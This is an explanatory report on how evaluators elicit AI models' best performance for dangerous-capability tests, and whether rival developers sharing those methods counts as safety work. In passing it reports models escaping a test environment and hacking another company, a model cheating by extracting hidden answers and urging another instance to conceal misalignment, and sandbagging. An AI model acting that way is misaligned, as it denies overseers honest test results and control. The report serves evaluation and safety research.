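# Capability elicitation and capability enhancement: can rival AI developers treat joint elicitation research as safety work?

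## Why testing for dangerous capabilities requires drawing out a model's best performance

Capability elicitation is the work testers do on or around a trained AI model to bring out its best performance on a task. They do it to learn whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, because a model that fails a test of these abilities with a careless prompt may pass with a good one. Capability enhancement is a change that makes a model or product perform better for its users. Both use much the same methods: better prompts, tools, software that lets a model work in repeated steps, and further training. This overlap complicates joint elicitation research by competing companies, because what they call safety research might also improve each company's products.

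### From trained model to working agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs text, images and audio through a network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad information but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

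Post-training adapts a model after pre-training. It needs less computing power than pre-training but a good deal of human labour. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

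A model needs software around it before anyone can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and content processing. Scaffolds are a kind of surrounding software that matters especially for testing. A scaffold gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can work as an agent. The agent makes a plan, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and plans again.

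A model's performance can also improve with more inference compute, the computing power it uses when it answers or acts rather than during training. The report gives an example using a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model without intermediate reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends that answer. A reasoning system, which writes out its steps first, tries a pencil and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

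According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more initial training. How well a given set of weights performs therefore depends on what someone has built around it and how long they let it run.

### The tests and the thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and operate elsewhere. The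 paper is concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill alone does not qualify. Two biology studies show why this distinction matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But carrying out a protocol also takes materials and bench skills, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

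Developers attach consequences to these tests through safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer takes on new obligations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying these levels first among the core components of any framework. Google calls its own thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition of them as levels at which models without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

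OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A system that reaches High must have safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about who the user might be. One of its thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. To address this risk, Anthropic plans classifiers that guard against misuse, controls on who gets exemptions from them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

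These documents started as voluntary policies, and most of what they contain is still voluntary, but legislators have drawn on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws for which the frameworks served as a foundation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found provisions on capability elicitation in seven of the policies it compared: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

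On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an upcoming model, Astra, after internal evaluations and expert assessments. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

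Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned run. Astra was one reason. Another was that in July, other OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported Astra's release on September 4, about a month after the first announcement. By then OpenAI had classified it as Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system's kernel during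 expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them.

In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the capability. A company that follows this rule tightens its controls unless its tests can rule out the danger, so it matters a great deal whether a negative result is reliable.

### What a weak test misses

Success on these tests is stronger evidence than failure. A model that writes a working exploit clearly has the skill, but when a model fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, no command line, or agent software that accidentally cut off the instructions. The elicitation gap is *c* − *s*, where *s* is the score the test recorded and *c* is the score that better elicitation would have reached. If a safeguard becomes necessary at score *T*, the test wrongly clears the model whenever *s* < *T* ≤ *c*. Real thresholds rarely come down to one number, but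 experts who weigh many results together can make the same error.

These gaps can be large. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, could significantly raise its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites work by Glazunov and Brand that improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times with techniques including tool use and chain-of-thought. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, writes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation techniques bring improvements comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. The factor by which training compute would have to rise to match a technique's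 improvement is called its compute-equivalent gain.

These numbers make it hard to trust a score without knowing how testers elicited the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, describes a capability claim that leaves this out as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The numbers don't predict the gap in the next test, though, because the 20-fold case is a maximum on one benchmark, and a tester who already uses good tools has less room to improve the result.

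The similar-sounding "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mainly concerns nearly the opposite problem, that models often do better on tests than in messy practical work. The same model can have both problems. It may be less useful to an office than its benchmark scores suggest, but more useful to a skilled attacker than its safety tests suggest.

In its guidelines for evaluators, METR gives three reasons for measuring a model after some enhancement instead of exactly as the developer supplies it. One is that the model may later change. A developer may publish the weights, a thief may steal them, or an employee may alter them, and whoever holds them can fine-tune the model for a particular task. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that red teams, the testers who play the attacker, be able to make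 reasonably foreseeable enhancements themselves. Cyber testers would need to add tools, and biological and chemical testers would especially need to fine-tune the model, including on specialist material.

Perfect security for the weights would not remove the problem. METR also notes that nobody can easily put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and many users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. This was more a failure of the system's refusals than a hidden skill, but it came to light as a hidden skill might, when someone tried an input that the testers had not.

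METR's remaining reason is that a developer could tune a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the relevant ability. Active elicitation makes this harder, because an outside evaluator who fine-tunes and re-prompts the model may recover the suppressed ability. Shevlane and colleagues had a related worry that developers might train models to pass external audits, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

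*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard for a tester's effort at what a motivated bad actor would put in, but notes that there is always another way to improve a model's score, so testing has no clear end point. The "ceiling" that a good test aims for therefore depends on the skill and budget of whoever is using the model, and is higher for a state than for a lone novice.

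### The argument against joint elicitation research

Evaluators describe their own work in terms that a product team would recognise. One developer's safety framework, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, defines elicitation as "applying capability enhancing techniques to advance understanding of a model's full capabilities". UK AISI writes of experiments that "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, and wants shared practices across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities". Someone suspicious of cooperation between rivals can build an argument on this:

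1. A sound evaluation must come near the model's ceiling.
2. The methods that bring an evaluation near the ceiling also improve products.
3. Rivals who develop those methods together therefore share product improvements.
4. Collaboration that yields product improvements does not count as safety collaboration.

Hence joint elicitation research does not count as safety collaboration.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the premises. The first rests on the reasons for elicitation given above. The second is a claim about engineering that measurements could support or undermine. The third depends on what the partners share with one another. The fourth is a rule for classifying collaborations, which measurements alone cannot settle.

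If the argument holds, evaluators could lose joint research as a way to close elicitation gaps that testers working alone may leave open. A developer that contributes a good technique to a joint project may find it in a competitor's next release. Competition lawyers have to decide whether an agreement between rivals is a safety measure or a pooling of commercial research that antitrust law should examine like any other.

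## How evaluators elicit a model's best performance, step by step

Of the elicitation techniques, only fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The others change its input, the software around it or how long it runs. The funder Open Philanthropy groups all of them as "post-training enhancements". *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, reports that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "performance optimisation". A product team would recognise every technique, usually under a different name.

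| Technique | What the evaluator changes | What a product team would call it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions and examples the model reads | Prompt engineering |
| Tools | What the model can operate, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser | Tool integration |
| Choosing the best of several answers | How many answers the model produces, and the rule for picking one | Best-of-n sampling or reranking |
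| Scaffold | The software that runs the model in repeated steps and manages its memory | Agent development |
| Several model instances | How many copies work on the task, and the role of each | Multi-agent design, or subagents |
| More inference compute | How long the model may work, or how many attempts it gets | A higher reasoning setting or usage limit |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Post-training or customisation |

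### The techniques at work

Evaluators can start with prompting, which takes the fewest resources. UK AISI uses prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or to split a task into parts. An evaluator can also reword instructions that the model misread, or have a second language model propose and compare versions. A prompt that suits one model may fail on another, so giving every model the same wording makes the results easier to compare but may reveal little about what each model could do.

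Tools let a model act and respond to the results. With a command line, for example, it can run an attack on a test server, read the error message and try again, rather than only describe the attack.

Taking several answers helps because a model that usually fails may still succeed sometimes. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An attacker benefits from the extra attempts only if he can tell which one worked. He can tell with an exploit, because it either gives him access to the machine or doesn't. But he may need a laboratory to check a protocol for making a pathogen.

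Evaluators and product teams come closest to building the same thing when they build scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with two commercial ones, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In ReAct, the simplest, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe runs several instances of the model before each action. One advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated action. Codex is a simple loop, much like ReAct. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps.

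The commercial scaffolds did not clearly outperform the others on METR's software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the results). With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This may be partly because companies build these products for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to save its changes for a user who did not exist. The comparison covers only two models, and METR describes its own versions of the commercial scaffolds as unpolished. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that tuning a scaffold for commercial use will automatically improve it for evaluations, or the reverse.

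An evaluator can spend more inference compute by letting one attempt run longer or by starting several in parallel. A longer attempt lets the model explore and correct its mistakes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this compute in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

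UK AISI therefore treats capability as a curve over compute. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual compute budget. Extra compute seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

Fine-tuning a model for an evaluation includes ordinary product work, such as teaching it to follow instructions and use tools, but also work that few product teams would want to ship. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. Evaluators may prompt a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to do what users ask, including dangerous requests, and they can use the same model for many tests. They may instead train the model on the specific dangerous task, which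 requires new training for each capability.

### METR's 2024 procedure

In March 2024, METR published the fullest public procedure for combining these techniques. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all of that improvement first.

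The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model for instruction following, tool use and general agency, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output. It must also help the model manage tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have significantly better ones. An evaluator with several versions of a model or scaffold must use the one that performs best.

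The evaluator then runs the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks. The final score comes from a separate test set. After each practice round, the evaluator reads the failures and sorts them by how easy they are to fix.

A spurious failure is easy to fix and provides no evidence about the model's underlying ability. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, wait for a human's approval that will never come, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR treats such a failure as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. Spurious failures also tend to recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task should be easier than it is. Bugs in the agent, the task or the computing infrastructure count as spurious too.

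Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a tricky technical concept or fail to use information from earlier in a long task.

When a failure comes from a trade-off, the easy fix may cause problems on other tasks. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would let it finish this task but might cause careless errors in the next one.

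The evaluator must fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears on the test set. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the failure as a success. The evaluator makes an honest effort to fix real failures on the development set but must leave any that remain on the test set. METR lets evaluators either treat trade-offs as spurious failures and fix them even on the test set, or work on them on the development set and leave any that remain on the test set.

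Practice can stop once the spurious failures are gone and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure. It can also stop after the evaluator has fixed the top five causes, if those fixes only reveal new types of failure.

This system gives whoever sorts the failures considerable power, and a developer that wants a low score has a motive to label an easily fixed failure as a real one. METR addresses this by letting a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. Each failed run needs a summary of what happened and a permissible reason for letting the failure stand.

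Evaluators also look for warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has overfitted the agent to the quirks of the development tasks. If the total score falls significantly after researchers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

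METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless its prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should reach the same score without the password as the model gets with it.

At the end of the procedure, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to prove that no such improvement exists, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one within a week. METR says that, ideally, another team would later make a serious attempt to beat the score.

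METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but acknowledged that the work is labour-intensive and can err in either direction. An evaluator who mistakes a real failure for a spurious one overestimates the model, while a limitation that never shows up as a specific failure may go uncorrected.

### One hundred runs and three scores

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts on a test set and succeeds in 40. The evaluators read the other 60 transcripts and find 25 spurious failures, 20 trade-offs and 15 real failures. The model's score then depends on which of these failures they count as successes.

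| Failures forgiven | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% |
| Spurious | 40 + 25 | 65% |
| Spurious and trade-off | 40 + 25 + 20 | 85% |

METR's guidelines rule out the 40% score, because evaluators must fix spurious failures, but permit either of the other scores. If a developer has promised to add new safeguards at 75%, whether it must add them depends on how the evaluators treated trade-offs.

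The score also depends on how evaluators correct for the 25 spurious failures. Suppose they rerun those attempts instead of counting them as successes, and the model succeeds in 18. The score is then 58% instead of 65%, so the choice of method would determine whether the same model, with the same first 100 attempts, crosses a 60% threshold.

### METR's current practice

METR now reports many results as a time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that keeps the separate development and test sets but is simpler than the 2024 guidelines. The evaluators choose a scaffold on a small development set and make any changes needed to deal with spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task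 in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's description does not mention trade-offs.

How evaluators sort failures still affects the result. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When it left out seven tasks with faults such as ambiguous instructions, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR considered this increase small compared with its overall uncertainty, and warned that a correction based only on failed runs is highly biased.

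Evaluators now partly rely on developers to assure them that elicitation was good enough. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for the evaluation of GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify this statement. Such assurance is useful because a developer knows its model better than an outside team that has had it for two weeks, but the evaluator then depends on the developer to share its best methods.

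Successes can be as hard to classify as failures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

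METR's work now extends beyond testing single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR still evaluates individual models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

### UK AISI's checklist

While METR's guidelines focus on how to handle failures, UK AISI wrote its checklist to make elicitation experiments comparable across its teams. The researchers first measure a baseline score without the new technique, because a scaffold that reaches 50% looks much less impressive if a plain prompt reaches 48%. They also choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment.

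The checklist guards against data leakage, which happens when test material gets into the data researchers use to improve the agent. A leak can make a technique look effective when the agent has merely seen the answers. Researchers must also allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on.

Researchers report both positive and negative results in a consistent format, so a colleague who learns that a prompt did nothing for three models can skip it on the fourth. The checklist also covers detecting and fixing glaring failures, providing suitable tools and trying every prompt technique that might help. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

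Evaluators have to read many transcripts to find egregious failures. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive ways that models fail.

The International Network has since added numbers to the rule on data leakage, drawing on UK AISI's protocol. It recommends that evaluators divide a benchmark into three non-overlapping parts. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. For a benchmark of 100 questions, that could mean 3, 72 and 25. Evaluators should not look at the final part while tuning, and should record each change they make, their reason for it and its effect. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and which provider served the model, because the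 way a provider runs a model can make it materially more or less capable.

METR's repairs at test time are hard to reconcile with this rule. An evaluator who fixes failures after seeing the test set may overstate what the model can do, but one who never fixes them may judge a dangerous model safe because a trivial fault made it fail. The International Network's document is mainly about automated tests such as multiple-choice questions, while METR's is about agents on long tasks, where a trivial fault can ruin hours of otherwise good work.

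### How much elicitation is enough

When testing for misuse risks, evaluators can judge whether they have done enough by comparing their effort with a likely attacker's. According to UK AISI, attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. It aims to put an upper bound on how dangerous a model could become if a person prompts it, builds a scaffold for it or fine-tunes it. A red team stands in for the attacker, so it needs at least as much labour and skill as the attacker has. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger than the whole pool of lone-wolf terrorists and more skilled on average. If the contractors cannot get a dangerous result, a lone terrorist probably cannot either. But the contractors cannot match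 the entire open-source community, which may keep improving a published model for years.

The comparison also goes out of date as scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation at intervals, which works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers and the developer can still respond. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy listed as open questions how to quantify elicitation effort and which advances should trigger a new evaluation.

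An attacker's budget is easier to estimate than their skill. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many criminals could afford that, so an evaluator who stops at 2 million tokens to save money is assuming an implausibly small budget for the attacker. Evaluators spend much more in total because they need many tasks and repeated runs, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

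Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose a budget. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Cost per success tends to be high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget is economical, but it may not show the most the model can do, and a state that badly wants one working exploit may spend far more. UK AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as compute increases.

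Redwood's other category, generalization-bounding elicitation, concerns danger from the model's own behaviour. A model might behave harmlessly in every test, then do something dangerous when it meets a certain input in real use. It might also sandbag, deliberately underperforming to look safer than it is. Here the evaluator needs a stand-in at least as dangerous as the original model could turn out to be. A larger red team does not solve this problem if the model holds back whenever it recognises a test.

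Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can provide such a stand-in, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and training removes the habit. In an example from Redwood Research, an evaluator collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest, one of which measures whether the model can collude with other AI systems. If the model sandbags only on collusion, it won't underperform during training, so training won't correct the sandbagging, and the low test score will look like a lack of ability.

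Another weakness of training on human examples is that a model's best strategy may not be a human one. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might do worse. Reinforcement learning can discover strategies that no human would demonstrate, but it depends on graders who can tell the model's best work from weaker work.

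When Redwood Research published its analysis, it thought that models were barely capable of the reasoning that targeted sandbagging requires, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. This is now harder to assume. METR found no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but expected that the model could easily recognise when METR was testing it. Seven months later, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

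## Whether elicitation reveals an ability or creates one

Suppose a model fails a hacking test, then passes after evaluators fine-tune it and give it better tools. The evaluators can't tell from the score whether they revealed an ability the model already had or created one it lacked.

Elicitation looks like measurement if it only reveals abilities, and rivals who share a method are then sharing a better way to test. But if it creates abilities, as a product team does when it adds a feature, sharing the method looks like joint development. The distinction doesn't settle the commercial question, because a product team would gladly pay for a method that only reveals an ability if it made a model do reliably what it used to do one time in fifty.

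### Two definitions

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words into English may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

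This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, even very light fine-tuning.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a definition that also covers training. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creates one if it changes the set. The word "practically" matters because language models give at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts. If any probability above zero counted as having an ability, training would hardly ever create one.

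Their mathematics describes training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer *y* a probability *q*(*y*) proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

where *p*₀(*y*) is the original model's probability for that answer, *R*(*y*) is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 99% of the time. The correct answer becomes the more likely one once its advantage in reward, divided by *β*, exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. The model's score may then jump, although it could produce the correct answer all along. But if *p*₀(*y*) is zero, no reward can raise it, and the ability has to come from somewhere else, such as new data or a tool.

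Many useful abilities fall between these cases. A long task may require several unlikely steps in a row, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it. If search or feedback on partial solutions enables the model to finish, Li and Liu count that as a form of creation.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities in models on purpose. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a strong model when its prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning without the password. METR's suggestion that evaluators practise on password-locked models like these relies on the same idea.

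The researchers used five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, explaining the mistakes in faulty code, and a toy task in which small models applied a series of simple functions to numbers. In the coding task, for example, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights) learned to write code as badly as a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

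On tasks that call for long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because single-letter answers give the model much less information than full solutions. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others as well, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning did not bring performance up to the hidden level when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Code explanations never reached that level when the model was trained on the reference answers. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

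The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64. This often worked, but a model that started out very bad at mathematics produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

Other work from those years also suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities a model uses. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning barely changed the abilities its test models had learned in pre-training, and that further fine-tuning could revive an ability that seemed lost. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods meant to delete knowledge from a model. An attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pre-training, with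 every method tested.

The password experiments show that fine-tuning can reveal an ability with very little data, but not that every large gain from a little data reveals an existing ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour into their models deliberately, which may have made it easier to find than a naturally hidden ability. In the toy task, models that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

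### When the test teaches the model

In 2024, researchers also raised the more basic objection that an elicitation protocol may teach the model while testing it. Language models learn quickly from fine-tuning and from explanations and examples in a prompt. Suppose a model can add but cannot multiply. An evaluator writes a prompt that explains, with thorough demonstrations, how to multiply by repeated addition, and the model then multiplies correctly. The prompt may have revealed an existing ability to multiply, or it may have taught the model to do so. An evaluator who credits the model alone may overestimate what it can do without that prompt.

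Tools raise a similar problem of assigning credit. If a model solves a task using a search engine and a program that checks its answers, each part may deserve some of the credit. One suggestion is to divide it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each participant the average of what it adds to the joint gain over every order in which the participants could have joined.

This argument is convincing for prompts that contain a method, but much less so for prompts that contain almost nothing. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a small base model 120 problems from a mathematics competition. It solved 10% of them on an average attempt, and 13.2% when the researchers forced every answer to begin with the word "Alright". The word contains no mathematics, so it is hard to see what it could have taught the model. How much a protocol could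 teach depends on how much information it carries, and those who raised the objection suggested using information theory to tell the cases apart.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, took this route. They count the bits of useful information that a model absorbs from its training data. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in eight, that answer costs 3 bits, and a more expected answer costs less. For *n* training examples, the excess description length is

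EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the *i*th answer just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average cost on new questions.

Suppose a model's loss starts at 3 bits per answer and ends at 0.5 on each of two tasks. On the first task, the loss is 3 bits on the first answer and 0.5 on each of the next nine, so the EDL is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 bits. On the second, the model improves slowly over 1,000 examples with an average loss of 1.5 bits, so the EDL is 1,500 − 500 = 1,000 bits. The two tasks could have the same accuracy before training and the same accuracy after it, but the model absorbed 400 times as much information on the second.

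*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from one example. In a related experiment, when Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication, fine-tuning them on a task that needed it took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. So the same fine-tuning data can teach one model an ability and elicit it from another, depending on what each has already learned.

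Another clue is how many weights have to change. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to habits that models rarely show. An earlier search had found prompts that made one open-weight model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training the model on each habit while adjusting only 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims and none for the other two. When all the parameters were adjusted, the difference disappeared.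 Abilities may not follow the same pattern as habits. If they do, an evaluator who starts with heavy fine-tuning may get the highest score but lose the evidence of whether the model already had the ability.

EDL is a limited test of whether training revealed an ability or created it. It depends on the training algorithm, and a model that is only learning the required answer format can produce a misleading pattern. Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, where this question is most disputed.

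### The dispute over reinforcement learning

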